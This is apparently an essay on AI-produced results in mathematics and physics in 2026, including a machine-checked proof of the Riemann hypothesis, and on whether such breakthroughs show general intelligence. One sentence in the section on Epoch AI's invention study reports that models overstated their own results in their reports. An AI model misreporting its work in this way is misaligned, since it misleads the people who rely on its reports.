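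An earlier paper about the zeros of the zeta function listed Claude as its author. Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, but Claude produced and verified the argument. Alpöge and Ralph Furman studied the result and took responsibility for communicating it.

### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed logical rules. The archive contains 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of code, with no comments. Williams (2026) estimates in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is more Lean code than people had ever written.

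A machine-checked proof can still mislead people if it proves the wrong statement. Someone could define the zeta function incorrectly, for instance, and then prove something easy about the faulty version. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its shared library of mathematics, guarded against this with four criteria. They reported on 21 November, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, that the proof met all of them:

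- The statement is correct. It was already in the Mathlib library, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same proof file.
- The code proves that statement. Two independent programs compared Alpöge's theorem with the one in Mathlib and found that they match exactly.
- Every step is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

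The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so hidden code in the original files could not interfere with them.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that every file compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A separately written kernel, nanoda, accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems use. For the proof to be wrong, several independently written programs would all have to miss the mistake. The Riemann hypothesis is therefore a theorem, although the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to pay the $1 million prize it offered in 2000. Its president told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", as Forshaw (2026) reports in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean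 for mathematics?*

### A proof that nobody could explain

When the proof appeared, nobody could explain all of it, and Alpöge admitted that he had not mastered large parts. He and Claude had drafted a version in ordinary prose, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he chose not to publish it.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a shorter version of the formal proof. It proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original length, and Rubinstein reports that all six kernels he tried accepted it. Sernau's group also made a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines.

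Even the readable edition is computer code. Rubinstein has been writing a guide in the style of an ordinary mathematics paper, with help from three AI systems. His draft of 22 November runs to 265 pages and derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality. It reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about the argument, according to Plus Maths in *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

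Until mathematicians understand the proof, they can't easily say how original it is. Terence Tao of UCLA said in March that mathematicians prize problems like this one partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Claude's chain of theta lifts may be such a connection, but Williams reports that the proof was still too long and rough for anyone to know whether its ideas would help elsewhere.

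People may also have been closer to a proof than most mathematicians realised. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a draft of more than 900 pages without AI and had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced it a few hours after Alpöge's release. Masullo says the draft is far from ready and has several problems. If he can fix them, a person will have reached the result independently, though not first.

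### Navier–Stokes and the October manuscripts

Claude's proof followed other AI results in mathematics over the previous six months. On 20 May OpenAI announced that, for the first time, a language model had resolved a fairly well-known problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September the company solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the seven for which the Clay Institute offered $1 million.

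That problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations. For a fluid that keeps a constant density, which we can set to 1, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

∇·u = 0

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f any outside force. The question is whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether it can "blow up", with the velocity growing without limit in a finite time. In *OpenProblemBench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI's result as a proof that blow-up can occur in three dimensions when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official description of the problem allows such a force in a counterexample, though the behaviour of a fluid with no outside force is also an important question.

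An internal OpenAI model found this proof without a human mathematician supplying the argument, and Astra then put it into Lean. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on a rival proof, and they announced a stronger result on 20 November, the day of the Riemann announcement.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, all by an unreleased model. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), they contain solutions or progress on 372 problems, and the three withdrawn papers had a sign error. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, therefore overstates the achievement in saying that each manuscript solved a well-known and important open problem. One manuscript concerned the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis in which the zeros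 need only stay some fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can occur.

In an earlier post, *New Math from OpenAI*, Mowshowitz reported that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore made progress on roughly 9 per cent. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45 per cent of the papers came with code that a computer can check, so the majority still need expert readers. But no mathematician has published progress on hundreds of open problems in a day, and a low success rate matters little when each attempt takes so little human effort.

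### Calculations that physicists had kept to themselves

AI has had no comparable run of success in physics. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) write in *TheoPhysEval* that autonomous agents have not made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Their experiment shows that poor calculation is not the reason.

Experts contributed 50 unpublished problems in areas ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A typical problem would take a leading expert in the area about a day or less to solve. Some came from private research notes, but more often a physicist changed a calculation from a recent paper so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one.

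One problem is to calculate the Page time of a particular black hole in a four-dimensional spacetime. The Page time is when the entropy of the black hole's radiation stops rising. The solver has to find a paper on a similar case in five dimensions, adapt its equations and solve them numerically, taking care near points where the usual methods fail. The problem took Suvrat Raju, a co-author of both papers, about a day.

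With web access and no human hints, GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 answers right, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. Without web access it still scored 92 per cent, which suggests it had memorised much of the relevant literature. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model with publicly available weights, scored 54 per cent with web access and 50 per cent without.

Astra's score at first appeared to be nearly 90 per cent (the 92 per cent figure is its final score without web access). In *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, Kagan-Kans (2026) describes how Raju and his colleagues then gave the model the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra's answer was that the mistakes were in the human solutions, which was correct in all but one case. A score of nearly 90 per cent means five or six answers were marked wrong, so the physicists had made four or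 five subtle errors. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin admitted that one was his.

Letting a candidate dispute its own marks seems reasonable, because a physicist can redo a calculation once someone has pointed to the faulty step. Leakage is a more serious worry, and Chandra and colleagues can't rule it out because some contributors had used AI tools to help solve their problems. They also had to widen the marking scheme for two questions that didn't fully specify their conventions. Neither problem looks large enough to explain a nearly perfect score.

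The test is limited by the kind of problem it uses. Chandra and colleagues call these problems "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend an existing result. Before physicists reach that stage, they have to construct a theory, ask the right questions about it and turn those questions into calculations. For example, working out the drift of Mercury's orbit became a turn-the-crank problem only after Einstein had invented general relativity.

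Physicists have nevertheless changed how they work. Kagan-Kans reports that Edward Witten, the most-cited living theorist, has credited Claude Opus in recent papers. Karch checks one of his old papers with Astra every day, and it has comments on almost all of them. A Turkish physicist said Claude Opus 5.5 recreated the core of his doctoral thesis in ten hours, which had taken him a year and 500 pages of hand calculations.

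Others use AI on longer projects. Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist, has worked with Astra on a lattice version of the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles. A lattice replaces continuous space and time with a grid of points, which makes the equations easier for a computer to handle. The simplest grids give particles unwanted mirror-image partners, a problem physicists have known about since the 1970s.

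### A proposed quantum theory of gravity

In *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, a preprint that appeared on 25 November, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran of Stanford says that he developed several of the calculations and proofs with Astra over many months (Chandrasekaran, 2026). The work used about 400 million tokens of text, and OpenAI paid for the computing. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI shared the preprint online.

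Physicists often try to quantise gravity by treating it as small ripples on a fixed background. The method works for rough calculations, but more precise ones produce infinities that physicists can remove only by adding an endless series of unknown constants. The fixed background is also hard to reconcile with general relativity, in which spacetime itself bends and changes.

Chandrasekaran starts with a causal diamond, the region of spacetime containing every point that a signal could pass through on its way from one event to a later one. Two cones of light rays form its boundary and meet at a corner. Einstein's equations become much simpler on these cones, so Chandrasekaran can solve them there and describe the gravity inside the diamond by what happens on its boundary. He then applies quantum theory to the boundary, without first choosing a background spacetime.

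He draws several conclusions from this. Gravity focuses light rays, and he argues that the focusing keeps certain quantum quantities finite even when he includes waves of any length, however short. He also argues that a diamond of limited size has only a finite number of independent quantum states. From this he obtains the standard formula for the entropy of a black hole,

S = A / (4Għ)

where A is the area of its horizon, G is the gravitational constant and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, in units that set the speed of light and Boltzmann's constant to 1. He finds a small correction to this formula for large black holes that agrees with an earlier calculation by Ashoke Sen. Finally, he recovers Einstein's equations at low energies, with the leading quantum corrections.

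If every step were correct, this would be a serious candidate for the theory in Altman's question to David Deutsch. But Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist who works on a rival approach, writes in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026) that although Chandrasekaran is a serious physicist, the preprint "doesn't even come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity".

Oppenheim's main complaint is that the preprint tries to turn a classical theory into a quantum one, which can be done in many incompatible ways. The order in which position and momentum are multiplied matters in quantum theory but not in classical physics, so a single classical formula can lead to several quantum theories, and nothing guarantees that any of them describes nature. Chandrasekaran also solves some of Einstein's equations before applying quantum theory. Oppenheim expects that applying it first would give a different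 answer, and says Chandrasekaran doesn't check this.

He proposes three tests for any theory of quantum gravity, and thinks the preprint fails them all:

- It should explain a black hole's entropy by counting its microscopic states. The preprint uses an older, indirect method, and its argument that the number of states is finite assumes something very close to that conclusion.
- Its predictions should not depend on how physicists label the points of spacetime, a symmetry called diffeomorphism invariance. The preprint imposes this as an axiom, without showing that any theory satisfies all its axioms.
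- It should reduce to general relativity when quantum effects are small. The preprint's argument for this relies on a Hamiltonian, the operator that governs change over time, which it never constructs.

Oppenheim also had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles to this kind of theory and check the preprint against each. They listed 21 and judged that the preprint solves one minor obstacle, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and doesn't mention the other seven. This count deserves less weight than his own arguments because he didn't verify every detail and the agents chose which obstacles to include.

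Chandrasekaran acknowledges some of these gaps. His final section leaves open whether the symmetry of general relativity settles the order of the operators, and whether applying quantum theory first would give the same results, though he shows that it does in one simple case. He also hasn't calculated how two gravitons, the particles of gravity, scatter off each other at the strengths where the usual method fails, which he calls an important test for future work. He and Oppenheim therefore disagree partly about how much one can claim before filling these gaps.

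On 29 November, Christopher Mogni raised a more specific objection in *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"* (Mogni, 2026), which examines the argument that a diamond has finitely many states. Chandrasekaran measures a diamond's size with a "gravitational clock", which records how far light rays travel along the boundary before they reach the corner. Gravitational waves distort the bundle of rays, an effect called shear, which increases the reading. Chandrasekaran argues that an upper limit on the reading leaves a finite, nonzero number of states.

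Mogni shows that the limit may leave no states at all. The uncertainty principle prevents shear from being exactly zero everywhere, so shear always adds something to the reading. If we divide a light ray into twice as many small cells to describe the shear more precisely, each cell's minimum contribution doubles, so the total quadruples. As the cells shrink, the lowest possible reading rises above any limit we set. Mogni proves this only for a simplified version of the theory and says the full version might not have this problem.

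The usual remedy is to subtract the part of the shear that is present even in empty space. In the simplified version, Mogni finds that this has the opposite effect, and infinitely many states fit below the limit. He also finds that the argument for a finite number of states is circular, because it relies on a quantity being finite that is finite only if the number of states is. These objections leave the central step of Chandrasekaran's argument unproved, but they don't prove that the conclusion is false.

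Physicists could not have settled the matter in a day with an equivalent of the Lean checks because, as Oppenheim notes, they have no program that can determine whether a theory is right. A computer could in principle verify the algebra, but only experiments could show whether the equations describe gravity. Oppenheim expects AI to keep producing attempts at quantum gravity, and thinks the flaws in later ones may be harder to spot.

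### Where the models did worse

AI models solve open problems less often than their famous successes suggest. Li and colleagues collected 82 unsolved problems from the research literature, 46 in mathematics and 36 in physics, and gave seven models up to 12 hours on each problem, without web access. Four AI models graded the answers and, on average, rated 14 per cent of Astra's as complete solutions, compared with 7 per cent for the runner-up, GPT-5.6 Sol.

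All four judges accepted Astra's solution to a question about Linus Pauling's estimate of the entropy of ice. But they often disagreed on other problems, and credited Astra with between nine and 15 solutions. No human experts marked the answers, so even the average of the judges' counts is uncertain. In many of its other attempts, Astra made real progress but did not solve the problem. A score near 100 per cent would have been astonishing, because the collection includes Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to prove since 1742.

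These problems at least had a clear definition of a solution. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tried a less defined task, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It asked models to invent a way of training AI that worked as well as a recent human method they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. The models' reports also overstated these results.

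Epoch's study was a rediscovery test with a very recent target, much like the one Thomas Wolf suggests. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the human method, which is the usual problem with such tests.

The study is good evidence that those two models were poor at this kind of invention, but it covers only one task. It also compares them with a human success, and a fairer comparison would include the many researchers who try to improve AI training and find nothing useful. Both models are older than Astra and the unreleased systems behind the autumn's proofs, so newer systems might do better on a method they haven't seen.

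In each case below, people chose the problem. The AI systems contributed most of the strategy in mathematics, where a computer could check the results, and much less in the attempt at a new physical theory.

| Result | Who chose the problem | Who supplied the strategy | Method of checking | New concept or existing question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, from a question Riemann posed in 1859 | Alpöge at first, then largely Claude | Lean, with several independent checkers | Existing question, with a method that may prove to be a new concept |
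| Navier–Stokes blow-up | OpenAI, from the Millennium Prize list | An internal OpenAI model | Lean | Existing question |
| OpenAI's October manuscripts | OpenAI | An unreleased model, mostly after one prompt | Lean code for about 45 per cent, expert readers for the rest | Existing questions |
| TheoPhysEval | Physicists | Astra, with known techniques | Comparison with human answers, some of which needed correction | Small new results, no new concept |
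| Quantum gravity preprint | Chandrasekaran | Apparently Chandrasekaran, with Astra's help on calculations and proofs | Criticism by other physicists, no experiment | A proposed new framework for an existing question, not established |
| OpenProblemBench | Li and colleagues, from the research literature | The models | Four AI judges | Existing questions, mostly still unsolved |
| Epoch AI's invention study | Epoch AI | The models | Experiments that compared the gain with a human method's | Neither, since the models fell far short of the human method |

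## Would a breakthrough be enough to show general intelligence?

The proofs of autumn 2026 don't by themselves show that the systems behind them are generally intelligent, because much simpler programs have also done things that no person could. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program would have to be generally intelligent to beat everyone at chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second.

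Narrow programs have made discoveries too. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three short equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Alfred Tarski, one of the century's leading logicians, worked on the question without settling it. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP, which could only manipulate equations, searched for about eight days and proved that the three equations are enough.

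AlphaFold's predictions earned Demis Hassabis and John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold predicts where a protein's atoms will sit from the sequence of its building blocks, but it can't answer questions about what proteins are for. When Kantrowitz asked about AGI in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, Hassabis put protein folding among the achievements that fall short of it. He wants a new theory of physics, then equally original work across the other sciences and the arts, as well as the physical skill of an elite athlete. By that standard, a breakthrough in one field would not be enough. A month later, however, he called rediscovering general relativity a true test of full AGI.

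### Proposing and checking

A system can make a discovery by proposing a very large number of candidates and letting a computer reject the bad ones. One example is DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Hassabis mentioned to Kantrowitz as a way to discover new knowledge. A language model proposes changes to code, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. In 2025 it found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. Anyone can confirm the result by expanding the algebra.

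Suppose a model has one chance in 10,000 of writing a correct proof each time it tries. In 10,000 independent attempts, the probability of at least one correct proof is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰

which is about 63 per cent. In 50,000 attempts, it is more than 99 per cent. If an expert needed an hour to read each attempt, the first 10,000 would take about five years of full-time work. Lean can do the checking without an expert.

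The checker has to be extremely reliable. If it accepted one in every 100 wrong answers, it would accept, on average, one correct proof and about 100 wrong ones from the 10,000 attempts, so an accepted proof would have about a 1 per cent chance of being right. Lean's kernel almost never accepts a wrong proof, but a panel of people judging theories of quantum gravity might often accept a wrong theory.

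Automatic checking also helps train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, this method has driven the gains in mathematics and coding, and is harder to apply where success is less clearly defined. A computer can check a proof in minutes, but people may need a decade to learn whether a research question was worth asking. A model can therefore become much better at proofs without becoming equally good at choosing questions.

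The autumn's results took more than search. If every step of an argument offered ten plausible continuations, a 30-step argument would have 10³⁰ possible routes, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 30 trillion years to try them all. To prove the Riemann hypothesis in a few weeks, Claude had to propose unusually good steps. People also make discoveries by guessing and checking, as Kepler did with planetary orbits. It is still unclear how far good guessing in mathematics extends to everything else.

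### Does success spread to other tasks?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, the computer scientists Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their evidence includes a trial in which AI agents attempted open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

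Benchmarks may hide some of the gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the longest tasks that models can finish with 80 per cent reliability. The estimate extrapolated from benchmark scores is 33 times the figure OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times Google's. The extrapolation could account for part of the difference, but a factor of 33 is large enough to separate a four-hour task from one that takes more than three weeks of full-time work.

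Benjamin Todd thinks people who make this argument confuse being worse at something with not improving at it. *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) cites a collection of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Experts and models both score each argument, and the models' scores have moved steadily closer to the experts'. On a set of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16 per cent in November. Todd's explanation is that tasks differ only in how quickly and accurately someone can check them. He says the usual training methods still work when checking is slow, and skills learned on checkable tasks partly carry over to the rest.

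These trends are good evidence against a permanent barrier, but weaker evidence that the gap has closed, since 16 per cent is a low score and agreement with experts about existing arguments is easier to measure than the ability to invent a good one. Todd estimates that AI is a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check. If so, a model that proves a great theorem today still lacks abilities that its successors may have in two years.

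Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about the dangers of advanced AI, also expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to spread. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he says they should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That would cover a great deal, including much of AI research. But the prediction doesn't cover the many ordinary skills that are hard to test definitively, such as calming an angry customer without giving away too much.

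A defender of breakthrough tests could reply that Claude and Astra are very different from EQP, because the same kind of model that proves theorems can also draft a contract and explain a joke. This difference is real and makes general intelligence much more plausible in their case. But the evidence of breadth comes from drafting the contract and explaining the joke, and it would be just as strong if the model had never proved a theorem.

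### A proof that gives people no understanding

Some people who think a discovery alone is not enough add conditions. In Sam Altman's quantum gravity example, the system should also be able to explain how it solved the problem. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (December 2026), the mathematicians and philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further, arguing that a proof should be something people can share and understand, and that it should give them insight, which the AI proofs have not done.

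Mathematical proof is special because a reader can, in principle, check a proof without taking anyone's word for the result. Until recently, proving a theorem also required understanding the ideas that make it true, which other mathematicians could then use. Nobody can read 17 million lines of Lean in this way. McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, made the same point about the Riemann hypothesis, saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

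De Toffoli and Duede concede that human proofs often have gaps and small mistakes, and that mathematicians rely on tools from fields they don't know well. Anyone could also run several independent checkers on the Riemann proof, which would give them a better reason to believe it than most readers have for believing a long journal paper. Their argument is therefore much stronger about understanding than about truth, because mathematicians would still want to know why the hypothesis holds after it was proved.

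Their standard is about mathematics, and applying it to intelligence is a further step. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that solving Erdős problems falls far short of what someone like Srinivasa Ramanujan could have done. Ramanujan filled notebooks with thousands of formulas, mostly without proofs, and credited some of them to a goddess who visited him in dreams. He would have struggled to meet Altman's condition. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, took about 100 mathematicians more than 10,000 pages, and hardly anyone has understood all of it. Most scientists can explain most of their results, but people don't generally doubt the intelligence of those who sometimes can't.

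An explanation is also harder to check than a formal proof. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (2026) points out that a correct formal proof of a theorem does not show whether somebody's informal argument for the same theorem is sound. For example, Lean can confirm that there are infinitely many primes. Someone might explain this by saying that if you multiply the first few primes together and add 1, you always get a new prime. But 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 is 30,031, which is 59 × 509, so the explanation is wrong even though the theorem is true. An AI could likewise give a valid proof in Lean with a mistaken account of why it works.

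Good explanations may also require a separate skill. *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (2026) predicts that turning a formal proof into one that conveys its main ideas will be much harder than the reverse, because the writer has to know the context and the audience. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) finds that AI systems tend to rebuild results from the foundations where a person would cite a well-known theorem. This may make their proofs less intuitive, though readers could learn to expect the habit and different training might change it.

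A practical test would be to have the system teach its main idea to a graduate student, who then tries to use it on a related problem. If the student succeeded, that would be good evidence that the system can explain mathematics, but it wouldn't show whether the system can do anything outside mathematics.

### Choosing the problem

Altman also wanted the system to explain why it had decided to work on quantum gravity, and David Deutsch considers the choice of motives central to human thought. Many human scientists would struggle with this requirement, since supervisors regularly give doctoral students their problems. Urbain Le Verrier showed intelligence in solving a problem that someone else had suggested. In 1845 François Arago urged him to study the irregular motion of Uranus, and Le Verrier's calculations led astronomers to Neptune the next year.

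Choosing a problem is also trivial if any choice will do, since a program could pick one at random from a list of open questions. The skill is in finding a question that is important, unsolved and within reach. METR's models failed at something close to this when they designed evaluations. Todd cites a benchmark on which models are getting better at designing efficient experiments, but the testers set the goal, so the benchmark measures how well a model pursues a question that somebody else chose.

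An AI that never chooses its own problems may still be able to, because companies train their models to do what users ask. A model that abandoned a user's task to pursue its own question would be a bad product. A fair test would give the model a large budget, a free choice of subject and time to revise that choice. Experts who didn't know who had posed the question would then judge whether it was a good one.

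### Forming a new concept

Hassabis wants a breakthrough conjecture, or a new theory or genre of art. This is the condition that the fewest people would meet. Most scientists, including many who win prizes for their work, spend their careers applying concepts that others invented.

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) explains why people have tended to treat solving problems and inventing concepts as the same thing. He says the proof of his second-best theorem took only a few pages once he had found the right definitions, which was the hard part. Mathematicians rewarded each other for theorems, and this worked well for a long time because someone who settled a famous conjecture had almost always invented valuable concepts on the way. Bessis thinks AI has broken this connection, because a machine may prove a theorem without inventing any usable concepts.

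The Riemann proof might or might not show general intelligence. Yates suggests that it may be mathematics' equivalent of Move 37, which AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. But that comparison weakens the case that originality proves generality, because AlphaGo could only play Go, even though professional players studied its new ideas and adopted some of them.

These conditions have a similar problem, because a system could meet them all without the breadth that general intelligence requires. A system that reads and writes only mathematics could choose its own problems, invent beautiful concepts and explain them very well, but still be unable to plan a child's birthday party.

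### Have the critics moved the goalposts?

Critics who raise the standard each time an AI meets it can make a test impossible to pass. A fair way to judge whether critics are doing this is to ask whether they stated the new condition before the AI met the old one, and whether they would apply it to people. Here the old condition is solving a famous open problem, which AI systems did between September and November 2026.

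| Added condition | Do human scientists meet it? | When did someone state it? |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the result | Usually, with famous exceptions | Altman, September 2025 |
| Choose the problem | Some do, but many take one from a supervisor | Altman, September 2025 |
| Form a new concept or conjecture | Few do | Hassabis, by January 2026 |
| Give people understanding, or it isn't a proof | Usually, though some accepted proofs are too long for one reader | December 2026, after the Riemann proof |

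Most of the conditions therefore came first. The wish for understanding is much older than these systems. In 1994 William Thurston wrote that mathematicians should measure their success by whether they help people understand mathematics and think about it more clearly. *Mathematical Understanding* (Avigad, 2026) used the passage as an epigraph in April. According to McBurnett, Terence Tao argued at the International Congress of Mathematicians in the summer that the profession should give less credit for being first to a proof and more for explaining it well.

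Making understanding part of the definition of a proof is harder to defend against the charge of changing the standard after an AI has met it. De Toffoli and Duede accept that formal proofs are widely regarded as the ideal, yet they propose a different ideal after an AI has produced an enormous formal proof. Their proposal may still be right, but anyone who called Lean proofs conclusive before then should explain why they would reject one now.

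Bessis anticipated this in April, when he imagined a company proving the Riemann hypothesis within a year, with two million lines of Lean. He advised mathematicians to start saying right away whatever they would feel the urge to say afterwards. He recalls the passage in *Beyond the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), which he published three days after Alpöge's announcement.

It can also be reasonable to change a test after a machine has passed it. Hofstadter's prediction about chess assumed that only a general mind could play at the level Deep Blue later reached. Deep Blue reached it without general intelligence, so chess was no longer a good test. Someone who drops a test for this reason should be able to explain how a machine can pass it without being generally intelligent. Simply feeling that the machine isn't intelligent is not enough.

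### What a passed test tells us

Bayes' theorem shows how much depends on whether there is another way to pass. Let s be the share of general intelligences that would pass a breakthrough test, and f the share of other systems that would. If we start with a 50 per cent probability that an AI is generally intelligent, the probability after it passes is

s / (s + f).

The shares in this table are illustrative.

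| Share of other systems that would pass (f) | If half of general intelligences would pass | If 1 in 100 would pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 83% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 98% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.8% | 91% |

A breakthrough is strong evidence of general intelligence only if systems without general intelligence would make one much less often than systems with it. Being rare is not enough. Suppose 1 in 100 generally intelligent systems would make a breakthrough, compared with 1 in 10 narrow systems. A breakthrough would then lower the probability that a system is generally intelligent from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. Chess players often reason this way. When an anonymous online opponent beats one grandmaster after another, they suspect a chess program.

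The share f also tends to rise once a test becomes famous, because companies build systems to pass it. Hofstadter presumably thought in 1979 that a narrow program had almost no chance of becoming world chess champion, but eighteen years of specialised engineering proved him wrong.

The number of attempts also matters. If a narrow system could solve one open problem in 1,000, it would have about a 98 per cent chance of solving at least one in a batch of 4,000, the number that OpenAI gave its model. Solving one would then be very weak evidence of general intelligence, though solving hundreds would be much stronger. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky says one could reasonably ask of earlier results whether AI was just solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. A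 week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis around 2035.

A new theory of physics would probably be better evidence of general intelligence than a theorem. Kagan-Kans notes that experiment ties physics to the real world, and that nobody knows how soon AI will be useful on the least defined questions in physics. A system can't submit millions of theories of gravity to a program that grades them, so a narrow system has fewer ways to succeed. Altman's test is therefore stronger than one based on the Riemann hypothesis, provided physicists could establish that the theory was right.

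Breakthroughs in several unrelated fields would be stronger evidence of general intelligence than a breakthrough in one. Suppose a system has a 50 per cent chance of being generally intelligent, and that half of generally intelligent systems and a tenth of others would make a breakthrough in any given field. One breakthrough would raise the probability that the system is generally intelligent to 83 per cent. Breakthroughs in three fields would raise it to about 99 per cent if, within each group, results in different fields were independent. That is doubtful, since the same skill at algebra may solve problems in two different sciences. Physics, medicine and history would therefore be a better test than three branches of mathematics.

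The hardest number to estimate is f for language models, because they are neither as narrow as Deep Blue nor clearly as broad as a person. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind consider current models not yet general enough, so they would count the autumn's proofs as evidence that a system without general intelligence can pass. Eddy Keming Chen and his co-authors already consider language models generally intelligent, so they would credit the same proofs to general intelligences. Neither group can estimate f from these cases without first using some other test to decide which systems are general.

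## Is everyday reasoning a better measure?

The autumn's proofs aren't enough to show whether the systems behind them are generally intelligent. An obvious source of further evidence is everyday reasoning, which nearly every adult does about objects, people, plans, causes and unfamiliar small problems. Someone who has never discovered anything can still see that a sofa won't fit through a door, guess why a friend has gone quiet, learn to use a new till in a morning and change the dinner plan when the shop runs out of onions. None of this is impressive by itself, but adults manage nearly all of it on most days, including problems they have never met before. On this view, that competence is what makes them generally intelligent, so a machine should show breadth and reliability before anyone asks about its peak ability.

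A broad test of everyday reasoning would be informative whether an AI passed or failed. Suppose that 99 per cent of general intelligences would pass, along with 10 per cent of other systems, and that we start with a 50 per cent probability that an AI is generally intelligent. A failure would lower that probability to about 1 per cent, and a pass would raise it to about 91 per cent. Failing a breakthrough test would tell us far less. The weak point is the 10 per cent figure, which could be much higher if companies trained their models for the test.

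Demis Hassabis wants evidence of both scientific breakthroughs and reliable everyday reasoning. Asia Business Daily reported that when he proposed the Einstein test in India, he also complained that current systems lacked consistent generality and sometimes couldn't solve even simple maths problems. In 2025 he had pointed out that AI systems could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still made mistakes in school mathematics. People who can solve Olympiad problems almost never have such gaps.

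People make silly mistakes too, so a fair test of consistency compares the machine's error rate with people's on the same questions. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, but many students at leading universities answer 10 cents.

### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox, and he explained it by evolution. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to get better at seeing, balancing and grasping, and we now do these things without noticing any effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so we are still slow and clumsy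 at it. Perception was also harder to program than arithmetic, because people follow the rules of arithmetic consciously and can write them down, but nobody could write down how they recognise a cup.

If Moravec was right, how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines, so researchers have to test machines directly on tasks that people find easy.

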